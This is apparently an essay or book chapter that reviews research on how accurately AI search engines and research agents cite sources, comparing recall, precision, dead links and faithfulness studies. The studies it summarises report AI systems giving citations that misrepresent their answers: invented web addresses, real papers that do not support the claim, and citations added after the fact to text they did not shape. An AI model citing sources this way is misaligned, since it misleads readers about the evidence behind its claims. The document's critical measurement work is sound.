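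About half of the questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. The others included how-to queries, debate topics and essay questions from the entrance exam for All Souls College, Oxford. The researchers also took new questions from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum and submitted them to the engines as soon as they appeared, so that the engines couldn't copy the forum's answers.

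The raters were 34 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk who had passed a qualification test with personal feedback. They first scored each answer from 1 to 5 for fluency and for helpfulness. Then they removed sentences that made no claim about the world, such as "Would you like to learn more?" They judged whether the linked pages fully supported each remaining sentence, and whether each link gave full, partial or no support. Both judgments used the "according to this source" test of Rashkin and colleagues. Well-known facts such as "The Pope is Catholic" also needed a link, although Google had exempted such facts from LaMDA's citation score.

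| Engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Helpfulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

YouChat often gave no links, which greatly lowered the average recall. Without it, the average rises to 65%. NeevaAI had the advantage of not answering 22.7% of the questions, but it scored no better than perplexity.ai, which answered nearly all of them.

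Recall depended on the type of question. It averaged 63.4% on Google searches with a short answer in Wikipedia but 44.3% on the All Souls essay questions, whose answers an engine can rarely extract from a single page. Precision fell less, from 77.4% to 67.8%. Liu and colleagues suspect that when the search results don't contain an answer, the engine writes one anyway, without support.

Sparrow's 78% is most similar to precision, because both leave out statements that come with no evidence. Its 66% over all factual turns is closer to recall. The numbers are not directly comparable, however, because Sparrow's raters judged whole replies against one short excerpt, while Liu and colleagues' raters judged single sentences against full web pages.

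These ratings are better documented than those in the chatbot papers. On 250 answers that three people rated, pairs of raters agreed more than 82% of the time on every question. But only one person rated each answer in the main study, and rating an answer with links took about four minutes. That is a short time to read several web pages, so some verdicts were probably hasty. Liu and colleagues also note that their scores measure whether a reader can verify a sentence, not whether it is true.

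### Helpful answers and poor links

Bing Chat had the highest citation precision but the lowest helpfulness score, while YouChat had the lowest precision and the highest helpfulness score. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between precision and helpfulness, and conclude that answers that seem more helpful are often the ones with inaccurate citations.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Calculating the correlation from the four averages in the table also gives −0.96, so it appears to compare four products, not thousands of answers. With only four points, chance alone would produce a correlation this strong about one time in twenty. The helpfulness scores are also all within 0.3 points of each other on a five-point scale. Within one engine, the more helpful answers may still have worse links, but these averages can't show whether they do.

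Their explanation is that copying improves precision but makes answers less useful. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of *society*, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution from its search results. The links supported the statements, but the statements didn't answer the question. On BLEU, a measure of word overlap, Bing Chat's sentences scored 44.1 against the supporting passages, while the other engines scored between 22.3 and 30.0. Komeili and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they trained a chatbot to recite web pages. Copying doesn't fully explain the differences in precision, though, because perplexity.ai copied the least and still had the second-best precision.

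Readers evidently can't judge an answer's citations by how good the answer sounds. Raters found YouChat's answers very helpful even though they showed hardly any support.

### Checking every sentence against every page

Newer deep research agents run many searches and write reports too long for people to check by hand on a large scale. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) therefore had a language model do most of the checking. They put 303 questions to nine search engines and research agents. For each answer, their software built two grids with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One grid records which sources each statement cites, and the other records which sources support it. Comparing the grids shows which citations are wrong and which supporting sources the answer failed to cite.

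The scores resemble those of Liu and colleagues but are calculated differently. "Citation accuracy" is precision without credit for partial support, so the tram reply would probably score 20% instead of 60%. "Unsupported statements" are those that no single listed source supports. The sentence about 4,000 passengers would count as supported here because page 1 is on the list, but the sentence about the flood and the losses would not.

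| System, August 2025 | Statements per answer | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 142 | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5, web search | 35 | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| YouChat, deep research | 53 | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Gemini, deep research | 24 | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 37 | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 30 | 97.5% | 58.0% |

(The unsupported share covers only statements relevant to the question. For Gemini's citation accuracy, the paper's text gives 40.3% instead of 50.3%.)

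GPT-5's research reports did much better than the others and than GPT-5 with ordinary web search. But they were also very long, with an average of 142 statements, about 124 of them relevant. Of the relevant statements, 12.5% were unsupported, or about 15 per report.

Some of the other figures are hard to reconcile. Perplexity's reports averaged about six citations, of which 58% were accurate, so three or four citations per report should support a statement. Yet with 97.5% of relevant statements unsupported, each report would average much less than one supported relevant statement. For both figures to be right, nearly all the accurate citations would have to belong to statements that the software had classed as irrelevant, such as introductions. It would be unwise to rely on the exact numbers, especially as the automatic judge's verdicts on support correlated at only 0.62 with people's in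 a sample of 100. The auditors also left out about 15% of the pages because their software couldn't open them.

More than half of the questions concerned public controversies and were often slanted, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" Perplexity's ordinary search engine gave only one side in over 83% of its answers to these questions. Among the systems in the table, the share of one-sided answers ranged from 55% for GPT-5's deep research to 95% for Copilot. A one-sided answer could have perfect recall and precision if every link led to a page on the same side.

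### Journalists check the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the study *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) with the BBC. Broadcasters from 18 countries, 22 in all, tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages on questions about the news. Professional journalists rated close to 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion.

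An audit by the EBU and BBC found at least one significant problem in 45% of chatbot answers. Sourcing was the most common cause, with significant problems in 31% of answers. Some answers credited a broadcaster with a false claim it hadn't made. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, appeared in 20% of answers (EBU, 2025).

Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with less than 25% for each of the other three assistants. If all four contributed the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 17%.

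These percentages count whole answers, so they can't be compared with citation precision. Scoring whole answers can overstate or understate faults, depending on the rule for failing an answer. If an answer has ten links and each has a 95% chance of being right, there is a 40% chance that at least one is wrong (1 − 0.95¹⁰, assuming errors are independent). A journalist looking for any significant problem might fail an answer with one wrong link, while an auditor counting links would give the same chatbot 95%.

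The journalists came from the organizations whose work the assistants were summarizing, so they knew the stories well and had a stake in the result. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) reports that a Polish readership research organization later repeated the study and got similar results. The findings are therefore less likely to depend on one group of raters, although publishers also have an interest in how assistants treat the news. *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, 2026) still repeats the original figures in its report on a July 2026 EBU event, by which time the companies had replaced many of the models behind these assistants.

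### Half-right pages, wrong pages and pages that never existed

A bad link often leads to a page on the right subject that supports only part of the sentence. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an answer claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first direct image of an exoplanet (a planet outside the solar system) and had captured the Pillars of Creation, a cloud of gas and dust. A link to CNN supported the claim about the Pillars. The other link led to a NASA page about the first exoplanet that Webb had *confirmed*, a different achievement, so the raters gave it no credit. A reader who only glanced at the NASA headline could easily have accepted it.

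Some cited links don't work. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) used a program to request every web address that ten systems cited in answers to 100 research questions. If an address failed, the program looked it up in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The researchers classed the address as hallucinated if there was no archived copy, since a copy would show that the page had once existed and later disappeared.

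Between 5% and 18% of the links failed, depending on the system. Between 3% and 13% also had no archived copy, which suggests they were invented. Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research agent had the highest rate of apparently invented links, 13.3%, and cited the most links, 113 per question. OpenAI's agent cited 41 per question and seems to have invented 3.5% of them. Most of its other dead links had once led to real pages. The researchers call their estimates of invented links conservative, partly because they didn't count pages that block automated visits as failures. But the archive is incomplete, so a dead link to a real page that was never archived would count as invented.

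In a second test, on questions from 32 academic and professional fields, dead links were especially common in medicine. In Claude Sonnet 4.5's health care answers, 17.4% of the links were dead, compared with 4.0% in its mathematics answers.

Dead links are fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links before they answered, the share of links confirmed as broken fell below 1%, including a drop from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1. The tool couldn't classify about 10 to 20% of the links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated access, but a closer look at a sample suggested that most of these pages were real.

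In biomedicine, citations to real sources that don't support the claim seem to be a much bigger problem than invented citations. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested research agents on unsolved biomedical questions and checked 4,863 citations. Only about 35 (0.7%) referred to something that didn't exist. Many of those were clinical trial registration numbers from one model, GLM-5.1, whose output attributed them to its training knowledge. Among the real citations, 15.9% pointed to a paper that didn't support the claim, which is roughly twenty for every invented citation.

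The 15.9% figure comes from a language model, and people who checked a sample found fewer mistakes. They agreed only weakly to moderately with the automatic judges, with a kappa of 0.29 or 0.51 depending on the judge. The human checkers weren't experts, so they may have accepted papers that only sounded relevant. Even if the true rate were a quarter of the published rate, wrong papers would still outnumber invented ones five to one.

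### When the source is right but the model didn't use it

A citation can pass all of these checks and still give a false impression of where the answer came from. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. They call a citation post-rationalized if the model already had the answer from training and then searched for a document that agreed.

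The researchers give the example of a chatbot that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany. One retrieved document gives Berlin as the capital, and another praises its nightlife. A rater will notice if the model cites the nightlife document because it contains the word "Berlin". But if the model cites the document about the capital, the reply looks the same whether the answer came from that document or from the model's training. Comparing replies with sources cannot distinguish these two cases, so the researchers had to change the sources and see whether the replies changed.

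They tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that its developer, Cohere, had trained to answer from documents and cite them. The questions came from Natural Questions, and the model received five passages from Wikipedia with each one. The test had four steps:

1. The model answered a question and attached citations to particular phrases, such as "Emperor penguin".
2. The researchers took one of these phrases and added it to the end of a different document, without any context that would make it evidence for anything.
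3. The model answered the question again with the altered document among its sources.
4. If the phrase appeared in the new answer, the researchers checked whether the model now cited the altered document for it.

| Document that received the phrase | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but hadn't cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

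(The phrase came up again in 63 to 70% of the second answers. For random documents, the 12% is 116 out of 936.)

The abstract summarizes this as a lack of faithfulness in "up to 57% of the citations". That figure is the share of doctored documents that Command R+ cited under the conditions most likely to produce a mistake, not the share of its ordinary citations that were unfaithful.

The result is good evidence that the model sometimes chose citations by matching words. Word matching wasn't the only factor, or the random documents would have attracted more citations. The result is weaker evidence about where the answers came from, because the model could have taken "Emperor penguin" from a proper source and then added an extra citation to the altered document. The researchers also acknowledge that the test assumes the inserted text doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer. They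 tested only one model, in a compressed version that fits on a single graphics processor.

The finding matters most for systems that write first and search for sources afterward. Wallat and colleagues consider citations unfaithful "by design" if a separate search adds them to a finished answer, because a page can't have influenced text that was already written. LaMDA drafts before it searches, so its citations are unfaithful in this sense whenever it keeps a claim from the draft unchanged and only adds a link.

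It doesn't apply to everything LaMDA wrote, because the model could also rewrite its draft. Rafael Nadal's corrected age, for example, almost certainly came from the search result. So a single reply may contain one claim from the page and another from the model's training, both followed by the same link.

Searching first lets a chatbot be faithful to its sources but doesn't guarantee it, as Sparrow's outdated reply about Afghanistan shows. Rao and colleagues may have found a similar problem in four of OpenAI's search models, where none of the dead links had an archived copy. If the models had taken their links from search results, a few of the dead ones should have led to old pages that had since disappeared. The researchers suspect that the models wrote some addresses without retrieving them, but they couldn't inspect the systems to confirm this.

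Most people treat a citation as a sign that the chatbot looked at the evidence before answering, though a reader who finds the claim on the cited page may not care how the model arrived at it. A model that starts with a wrong answer and then searches for a page that supports it can often find one, even if most pages disagree, and its citation will then pass a test of support. To test whether LaMDA does this, someone would have to change the search result, for example by giving Nadal's age as 40, and see whether the reply changed too.
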